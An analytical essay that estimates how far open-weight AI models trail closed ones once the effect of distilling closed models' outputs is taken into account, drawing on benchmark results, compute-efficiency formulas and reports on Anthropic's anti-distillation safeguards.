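A new test can partly substitute for a private one, because developers have had no time to prepare for it. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported on a test of whether models could reason about photos of IKEA furniture during assembly. The best scores had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open models trailed by about seven months. Few developers are likely to have targeted such a test. But unlike many text benchmarks, it requires vision, so open models may trail because they are worse at interpreting images.

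A test of mathematical reviewing gave a result that looks much worse for open models. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence created MathErrataBench for *K2-Horizon* (2026), its report on a family of open models. The team identified 717 issues in 200 mathematics preprints, mostly from corrections that the papers' authors made in later versions. Each model read the original version of each preprint and listed the problems it found. Another AI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then judged which of the known issues were on the list.

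| Model | Weights | All 717 issues | 47 serious issues | Found and classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 77.4% | 95.7% | 42.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 54.1% | 83.0% | 22.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 53.8% | 80.9% | 30.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Closed | 51.9% | 78.7% | 26.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 51.5% | 89.4% | 25.2% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 48.8% | 68.1% | 26.5% |

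Astra beat GLM-5.3, the best open model, by 26 points, but it also beat every other closed model by at least 23. GLM-5.3 was within 3 points of Sol, Opus and Fable, and it found 42 serious issues, more than any of those three and close to Astra's 45. The result is therefore better evidence that Astra leads every other model than that closed models in general lead open ones.

The scoring may also exaggerate Astra's lead. Models lose no points for reporting a problem that isn't on the list, and Astra reported about 15 per paper, compared with 2 to 7 for the others. Some of its extra reports may be real errors that the papers' authors missed, but its score would be just as high if they were false alarms. The K2 Team also ran Sol and Fable at a medium reasoning setting and the other models in the table at their maximum, so Sol and Fable could probably have scored higher. The test is new, but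 its material is public, so a model could have read both the original papers and the corrected versions during pretraining.

Open models performed about as well as closed ones on CTI-REALM, a security benchmark in which a model reads a report about an attack, searches system logs for evidence of it, and writes a rule to detect it. Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues (2026), in *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights*, tested 19 open-weight and 7 closed models on 50 tasks. The benchmark normally allows 70 messages per task and gives a model zero for the whole task if it runs out. Under that limit, the open-weight Kimi K3 scored 0.69 out of 1, which was 0.01 higher than the closed GPT-5.6 Sol and well within the margin of error.

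With a limit of 300 messages, the small open model GLM-5.3-Flash came first with 0.74, ahead of Kimi K3 (0.72) and the closed models Grok 4.6 (0.71) and Claude Opus 5 (0.69). But a separate run of GLM-5.3-Flash scored 0.70, which would have put it third. Garg and colleagues therefore claim that the best open and closed models are equal and do not rank them.

The order at individual stages depended heavily on the scoring method. The table compares the benchmark's own scores with the scores Garg and colleagues calculated from each model's final submission.

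| Model | Weights | Attack techniques, original score | Attack techniques, as submitted | Log queries, original score | Submitted query tested first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Open | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Closed | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 0.71 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

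Sol trails both open models on the original scores for attack techniques and log queries, but on the revised scores it roughly ties with them on techniques and beats them on queries. The original techniques score gives credit for naming the right technique codes anywhere in the output, including the reasoning, even though the task never asks for them. OpenAI encrypts the reasoning its models return, so any codes they wrote there may have gone uncounted. This can't fully explain Sol's lower score, because Opus 5 also hides its reasoning and scored 0.71. The original queries score requires at least two different queries that return results, so it penalizes a model whose first query is right.

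CTI-REALM is a specialized test but not a private one. Anyone can download its tasks and answer keys, so an open developer could have prepared for it. Garg and colleagues also did not test the closed models Astra and Fable. Without those two, the best open models would have looked nearly level with the closed ones on MathErrataBench too.

### What a private test leaves in

Even a perfectly private test would not reveal the method gap. Suppose a closed model scores 82 on a public test and 80 on an equally hard private one, while two open developers' models each score 70 on the public test and 65 on the private one. For both open models, the gap grows from 12 points on the public test to 15 on the private one.

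Now suppose the first developer never used a closed model's outputs, and its public score was 5 points too high because it had targeted the benchmark. The second developer targeted the benchmark to the same extent but also trained on a closed model's solutions. Without them, it would have scored only 60 on the private test. On that test, the method gap is 15 points for the first developer and 20 for the second. We can't tell from the four public and private scores which developer is which.

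Targeting alone can widen the gap on private tests, so a wider gap doesn't prove distillation. An unchanged gap doesn't rule it out either, since a student model can apply what it has learned to new questions. For example, the K2 Team fine-tuned K2-Horizon's largest model mainly on text from the open models DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, and did not train it for MathErrataBench. It found 35.7% of the issues in that test, close to the 36.8% found by a Xiaomi model with nearly three times as many parameters. Part of that score may come from its teachers, but the newness of the test doesn't help us work out how much.

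A more informative comparison is between subjects in which a closed teacher answers and subjects in which it refuses. The Decoder uses this difference to explain why Kimi K3 trails American models by a wide margin at turning software flaws into working attacks. Anthropic's safety filters block advanced requests of this kind, so text collected from Claude would contain few good examples. K3 could then match Claude on ordinary benchmarks without having learned this skill. CAISI switched off such safeguards on the American models for its tests, which revealed abilities that an open developer could hardly have copied.

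This explanation fits the results, but so does a simpler one, that Moonshot put little effort into hacking. CAISI also calls its results preliminary. GLM-5.2 is a partial counterexample. Its developer, Zhipu, would have met the same filters, yet CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model when it came out, and AISI put it only four months behind on separate tasks. To show that a missing teacher caused K3's weakness, researchers would need to find the same pattern in several subjects that closed models refuse to discuss, and not find it in models trained without closed models' outputs.

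## How to adjust a gap estimate

Testing models on new or private questions does not remove distillation's contribution from their scores. Removing it requires knowing which models learned from closed models' outputs, how much computing power distillation saves, or how developers did when their access to closed models changed. Each of these can support an estimate of the method gap, though the estimates are rough for now.

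### Leaving out models that learned from closed outputs

The simplest approach is to exclude every open-weight model that may have learned from a closed one. The gap on a given day is then the best closed model's score minus the score of the best open model whose developer has documented that it used no outputs from closed models. Epoch AI publishes the necessary scores and release dates, but the training records are much harder to get.

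The rule has to exclude models whose developers don't disclose their teacher models. Otherwise, it would treat nondisclosure as evidence that a developer didn't use closed models. It also has to specify how to treat indirect use, as with Inkling, which learned from Kimi K2.5. The table applies both tests to the leading open models of early 2026 and to the most plausible candidates.

| Model | Public weights | Known teachers | Qualifies? |
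|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, GLM-5.1 | Yes | Not fully documented; all three developers face accusations | No |
| Olmo 3 | Yes | Documented, and its training included distillation | Not clearly |
| Inkling, K2-Horizon | Yes | Open models, including Kimi models | Only if the rule allows indirect use |
| gpt-oss-120b | Yes | OpenAI has closed models of its own | No |
| R1-Zero | Yes | None during reinforcement learning, by DeepSeek's account | Yes, but it dates from January 2025 |
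| Seed-OSS-36B | Yes | ByteDance reportedly restricts the use of rivals' outputs | Possibly |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | No | None, by Microsoft's account | Only as a stand-in |

None of the 2026 models with public weights clearly passes a strict version of the rule. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, released in 2025, may pass, but the South China Morning Post describes its 36 billion parameters as a modest size. A model that small is weak evidence of the best that open developers could do.

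Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, from June 2026, is closer to the frontier. Microsoft trained it and six other models from scratch on commercially licensed data, without distilling from other AI companies, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Unveils Seven In-House AI Models At Build 2026* (2026). It has about a trillion parameters and, by Microsoft's figures, solves 97.0% of AIME 2025 problems and 94.5% of AIME 2026 problems. Microsoft launched it as a private preview on its cloud platform, so it isn't an open-weight model, but it can still serve as a proxy for one because publishing the weights wouldn't have changed how hard it was to build.

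The estimated lag of Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 depends heavily on the benchmark. The Decoder's *Build 2026* (2026) places it roughly level with DeepSeek-V3.2, based on published results. DeepSeek-V3.2 has an ECI of 146.5, which OpenAI's o3 had already passed in April 2025. On this comparison, Microsoft was about 14 months behind, and 13 points below GPT-5.5 Pro. But Microsoft says its model matches Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test. Opus 4.6 has an ECI of 155.3 and was four months old at the time. If MAI-Thinking-1 were that good at everything, it would have been about 4 points below GPT-5.5 Pro. Until someone calculates its ECI, estimates of its lag can range from 4 to 14 months.

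Microsoft has since claimed that its three-trillion-parameter model MAI Base 2 beats Claude Opus 4.8 on an aggregate reasoning benchmark, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Develops Rocket AI Framework To Train Advanced Models Independently*. MAI Base 2 would be a better stand-in if Microsoft also trained it without a teacher model, but Microsoft's June statement covered only the seven models it announced then.

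Even with perfect records, developers who avoid distillation may differ from those who use it in other ways that affect scores. Microsoft can afford far more computing power than most open developers, which would make the method gap look too small. But MAI-Thinking-1 was its first reasoning model, and a late start would make the gap look too large. Some developers may avoid closed outputs because they can pay experts instead, and others because they are building small research models that don't need to compete.

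Comparing only developers with similar computing power would help, but it would leave a lot unexplained. By Epoch AI's estimates, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took almost the same computing power to train, and they were released 11 days apart in the summer of 2025. Qwen scored 145.8 and gpt-oss 140.8. OpenAI had better teacher models available than anyone else, so its lower score presumably reflects what kind of model it chose to release. The uncertainty intervals overlap, but a 5-point difference between two otherwise similar models could easily hide the effect of distillation.

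Recalculating the gap with one developer left out at a time avoids some of these problems and needs no training records. Moonshot's two models had the best open score for most of Epoch's window from January to May 2026. Replacing them with DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 raises the average gap from 8.1 points to at most 9.3. So if Moonshot had been the only open developer to gain from closed outputs, distillation could have narrowed the gap by no more than 1.2 points, or about a month of progress at the frontier's usual pace. The calculation doesn't cover the case where several leading developers distill at once, as Anthropic and the American agencies allege.

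### Turning a compute saving into months

Another approach starts from an estimate of how much computing power distillation saves. Suppose a developer needs an amount F of computing power to reach a given score with a teacher, and k times as much without one. Researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train models, so the amount needed for a given score falls over time. If it falls by a factor of g each year, the developer without a teacher will need kF / g^t after t years. It catches up when this equals F:

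g^t = k, so t = ln k / ln g years

added lag in months = 12 × ln k / ln g

With k = 3 and g = 6, for example, the added lag is 12 × 1.099 / 1.792, or 7.4 months. If open and closed models improve at the same pace, adding this to the measured lag gives the method gap in months.

| Compute saving from distillation | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 16 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 2 | 7.6 | 4.6 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
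| k = 3 | 12.0 | 7.4 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| k = 5 | 17.6 | 10.8 | 7.0 | 4.7 |

These figures are illustrative. The values of g are assumptions that cover a wide range, from the required computing power halving every 7.6 months to halving every two months. The values of k fit a weak guess by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that distillation reduces the required computing power several-fold. Ho points out that one of his examples used fewer training tokens and another had fewer parameters, and it isn't clear how either converts into computing power.

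For the method gap, k should include only the savings from closed teachers beyond those that open teachers could provide. If an open teacher were just as good, k would be 1 and the added lag would be zero.

The formula also assumes that the developer's computing power stays the same. If it grows h-fold a year, the developer makes up the difference faster, and the lag becomes 12 × ln k / ln(gh). Epoch's estimates for the May 2025 version of R1 and for Kimi K2.5, eight months later, imply growth of about 1.7-fold a year for leading open models. At that rate, the table's 12-month lag for k = 3 and g = 3 would shrink to about 8 months.

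Choosing g is hard because published rates of catching up may already include the effect of distillation. Researchers can estimate such a rate by comparing the computing power used to train an earlier and a later model with the same score. If the later model was distilled from a closed model, part of its apparent gain in efficiency came from that model.

Epoch's data show how misleading this kind of comparison can be. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, scores 142.0 and took an estimated 3.3 × 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. Zhipu's GLM-4.6 came within a point of it seven months later with 7.5 times fewer operations, which implies that efficiency improved about 29-fold a year. The May 2025 version of R1 matched it after only three months with 8 times fewer, which implies almost 4,000-fold a year. Efficiency can't have improved that fast. DeepSeek was probably already training its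 models more efficiently than Anthropic, and Claude 3.7 is also one of the models the American agencies accuse DeepSeek of distilling.

Using an inflated g makes distillation look less important. Suppose researchers find a 16-fold gain over a year, but a factor of three came from distillation. The true rate is then 16 / 3, or about 5.3-fold, and the added lag for k = 3 is 7.9 months instead of 4.8. No correction is needed if the early and late models gained equally from distillation, because the effect cancels out.

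### Comparing developers when access changes

Changes in access to closed models can provide evidence that doesn't depend on guessing k or g. The most useful comparison is between developers that relied on closed outputs and developers that didn't, before and after the change. Suppose the first group's yearly improvement fell from 14 points to 10, while the second group's fell from 12 to 11. The first group slowed by 4 points a year, but 1 of those points probably reflects something that affected everyone, such as a chip shortage. The other 3 are the estimated effect of losing access.

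ByteDance may be the best available example of a developer that didn't rely on closed models' outputs. In July 2026, its founder, Zhang Yiming, told the company's Seed research team that it would not rely on distillation even if it temporarily fell behind, according to TechNode's *Zhang Yiming says ByteDance's Seed team won't rely on AI distillation* (2026). The Standard's *ByteDance founder tells staff to avoid AI distillation The Paper reports* says he objected to using others' outputs to climb leaderboards in the short term. News outlets have called this a ban, but TechNode cautions that the report it relied on did not describe a company-wide ban on every form of distillation.

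The policy may be much older than the speech. Pekingnology's *ByteDance’s Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern* cites a Chinese report that ByteDance began restricting rivals' outputs in its training data as early as 2023. If so, the speech changed little, and we can only compare ByteDance with other companies. The Next Web's *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023* reports that several smaller Chinese developers had overtaken ByteDance by August 2026. It also reports that Anthropic had accused those developers but not ByteDance. Semafor's *ByteDance forbids distillation of rival AI models* (2026) reports that the policy caused intense debate inside the company.

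That is what we would expect if distillation helped a lot. Ho also guesses that Doubao Pro, one of ByteDance's models, performed poorly for the computing power it took, which is consistent with the same explanation. But he guesses the same about xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, so a large company can get poor results from its chips for other reasons. ByteDance may also have focused more on consumer products than on benchmarks. Most of the evidence is about ByteDance's closed models, so it is only indirectly relevant to the best open score.

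It is also unclear when ByteDance stopped using outputs from closed models, if it did. Fudzilla's *ByteDance may have nicked OpenAI's tech* reports that The Verge found internal documents showing that ByteDance had relied on OpenAI's API in nearly every phase of developing its Seed model, including training. Employees discussed how to hide the evidence. A 2023 ban could have been a response to this use, but the documents are a reason not to treat all of ByteDance's models as free of closed-model outputs. Lee and colleagues found fewer signs of distillation in Doubao than in most models, which is some evidence that a later policy had an effect.

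When closed developers hide their models' reasoning traces, as Google did with Gemini's, open developers lose the most useful training text but still get the answers. Researchers could check whether open models fine-tuned a few months later improved more slowly on problems that need long reasoning than on tasks where a short answer is enough. Any effect would be hard to recognize, however, because developers could switch to R1's traces, which have been free to use since January 2025, and some have allegedly found ways to extract hidden reasoning. Reinforcement learning also improved during this period and mostly helped with the same kinds of problems.

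Restricted releases, such as Anthropic's Mythos models, allow a cleaner comparison of open models' progress at the withheld model's best skills before and after its general release. But other closed models may have some of the same skills. Anthropic says that Zhipu extracted hacking skills from leading American models to develop GLM-5.3, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. US government testers judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model yet at cyberattacks. If Zhipu could learn from the other models, keeping one private would have had little effect. Withheld skills also tend to be dangerous, so safety filters may still block them after release.

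### Anthropic's safeguards of October 2026

Anthropic describes the largest and most recent reported loss of access in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026). The company writes that "early evidence" suggests it has cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. This figure refers specifically to reasoning. In The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic says distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before.

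Anthropic restricted the movement of reasoning data between accounts, added a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract it, and banned tens of thousands of accounts. It also started charging for blocked queries. The Tribune reports that Anthropic says the classifier wrongly flags less than 0.1% of requests, and that it has lost significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic because of the measures. Giving up that much business suggests the company is serious about the problem, but outsiders can't check the size of the reduction.

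*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) warns that a defense can work against some attackers and fail against others, and that people overestimate defenses when they don't specify the attacker. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. Suppose distillers had been collecting 100 units of text, and Anthropic detected 80 of them. If detected extraction fell by 95%, to 4, while undetected extraction doubled from 20 to 40, total extraction would fall by 56%, to 44.

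Even a real reduction of 99% might leave enough text to improve a model. Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba from May to July. One percent of that is about 1.5 million, nearly twice the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to train its distilled models. Many exchanges are short or useless for training, so the numbers aren't equivalent, but a developer that chooses its prompts well could still learn a good deal.

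Developers can also get text elsewhere. Lawfare (2026) describes usage logs in the Chinese AI industry as a by-product that feeds distillation, and Anthropic's blocks may not affect logs of ordinary customers' conversations. Developers could also switch to another closed model, though that may be getting harder. According to an analysis published by Fudan University, Bloomberg reported in early April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. OpenAI then stopped the campaign it linked to Moonshot in July. Because access shrank in several steps, it is hard to date the change or credit any effect to Anthropic alone.

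Scores will take time to reflect a change in distillation. Ho assumes that a new training run takes about three months, and developers need more time to test and release the model. Fine-tuning is quicker. For example, MiniMax redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours while Anthropic was watching. But losing access to a teacher model should take longer to affect scores than gaining it, because developers keep the text they have already collected. Three to six months is a reasonable guess for the first effects, though they could take longer for developers with large collections. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, which is too soon for its scores to show whether the safeguards worked.

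A modest effect would also be hard to see at first. Between DeepSeek-V3.2 in December 2025 and Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, the best open score rose at about 13 points a year. If losing access cut that rate by a third, the best open score after six months would be about 2 points lower than it would otherwise have been, while Epoch's uncertainty interval for Kimi K2.6 is almost 11 points wide. A convincing result would need several models from each group of developers, and probably at least a year of releases.

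### Reporting the gap

Until there is such evidence, a gap estimate should give the measured figure first and then a range for the method gap. One end of the range should assume that distillation contributed nothing, because nobody has shown that it raised the best open score by any particular amount. Distillation could also have lowered that score, but this is unlikely when developers distill deliberately.

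The other end has to rest on stated assumptions. For Epoch's estimate from May 2026, a saving of k = 3 and an efficiency gain of g = 6 would give the following:

| | Months | ECI points |
|---|---|---|
| Measured gap, January to May 2026 | 4 | 8 |
| Method gap if distillation added nothing | 4 | 8 |
| Method gap if k = 3 and g = 6 | about 11 | about 17 |

The last row adds 7.4 months to the measured lag and converts them into points at 15 a year. This calculation assumes that open developers' computing power stays fixed and that they would otherwise have kept pace with the frontier. With the full range of values used above, the upper end could range from 6 to almost 22 months. Starting from Epoch's stricter measure of six months instead of four would add two months to each figure.

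Readers also need to know which models the estimate depends on and what is known about their teachers. Here is that record for the four models that set the best open score:

| Model | Days in the lead | Known exposure to closed outputs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26 | Anthropic had counted over 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek by February 2026; US agencies also accuse the company |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70 | Anthropic had counted over 3.4 million exchanges by Moonshot by February, without giving dates |
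| GLM-5.1 | 13 | US agencies accuse Zhipu, but the exchanges Anthropic has counted came after this model's release |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39 | The same 3.4 million exchanges; Moonshot's further 23 million began in May, after release |

Moonshot's models led on 109 of the 148 days, so the method gap for this period depends more on what Moonshot gained from closed models than on what DeepSeek gained, although the dispute over DeepSeek is much longer. The entries also leave out untracked use, and the extent of that use is hard to know, according to Interconnects.

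Epoch's result might read: "From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Without closed models' outputs, the open models might have been four to eleven months behind, assuming that distillation saves at most two-thirds of the computing power and that training efficiency improves sixfold a year." Someone who thinks open teacher models could replace most of the text from closed models would use a k closer to 1, which would lower the upper figure towards four months.
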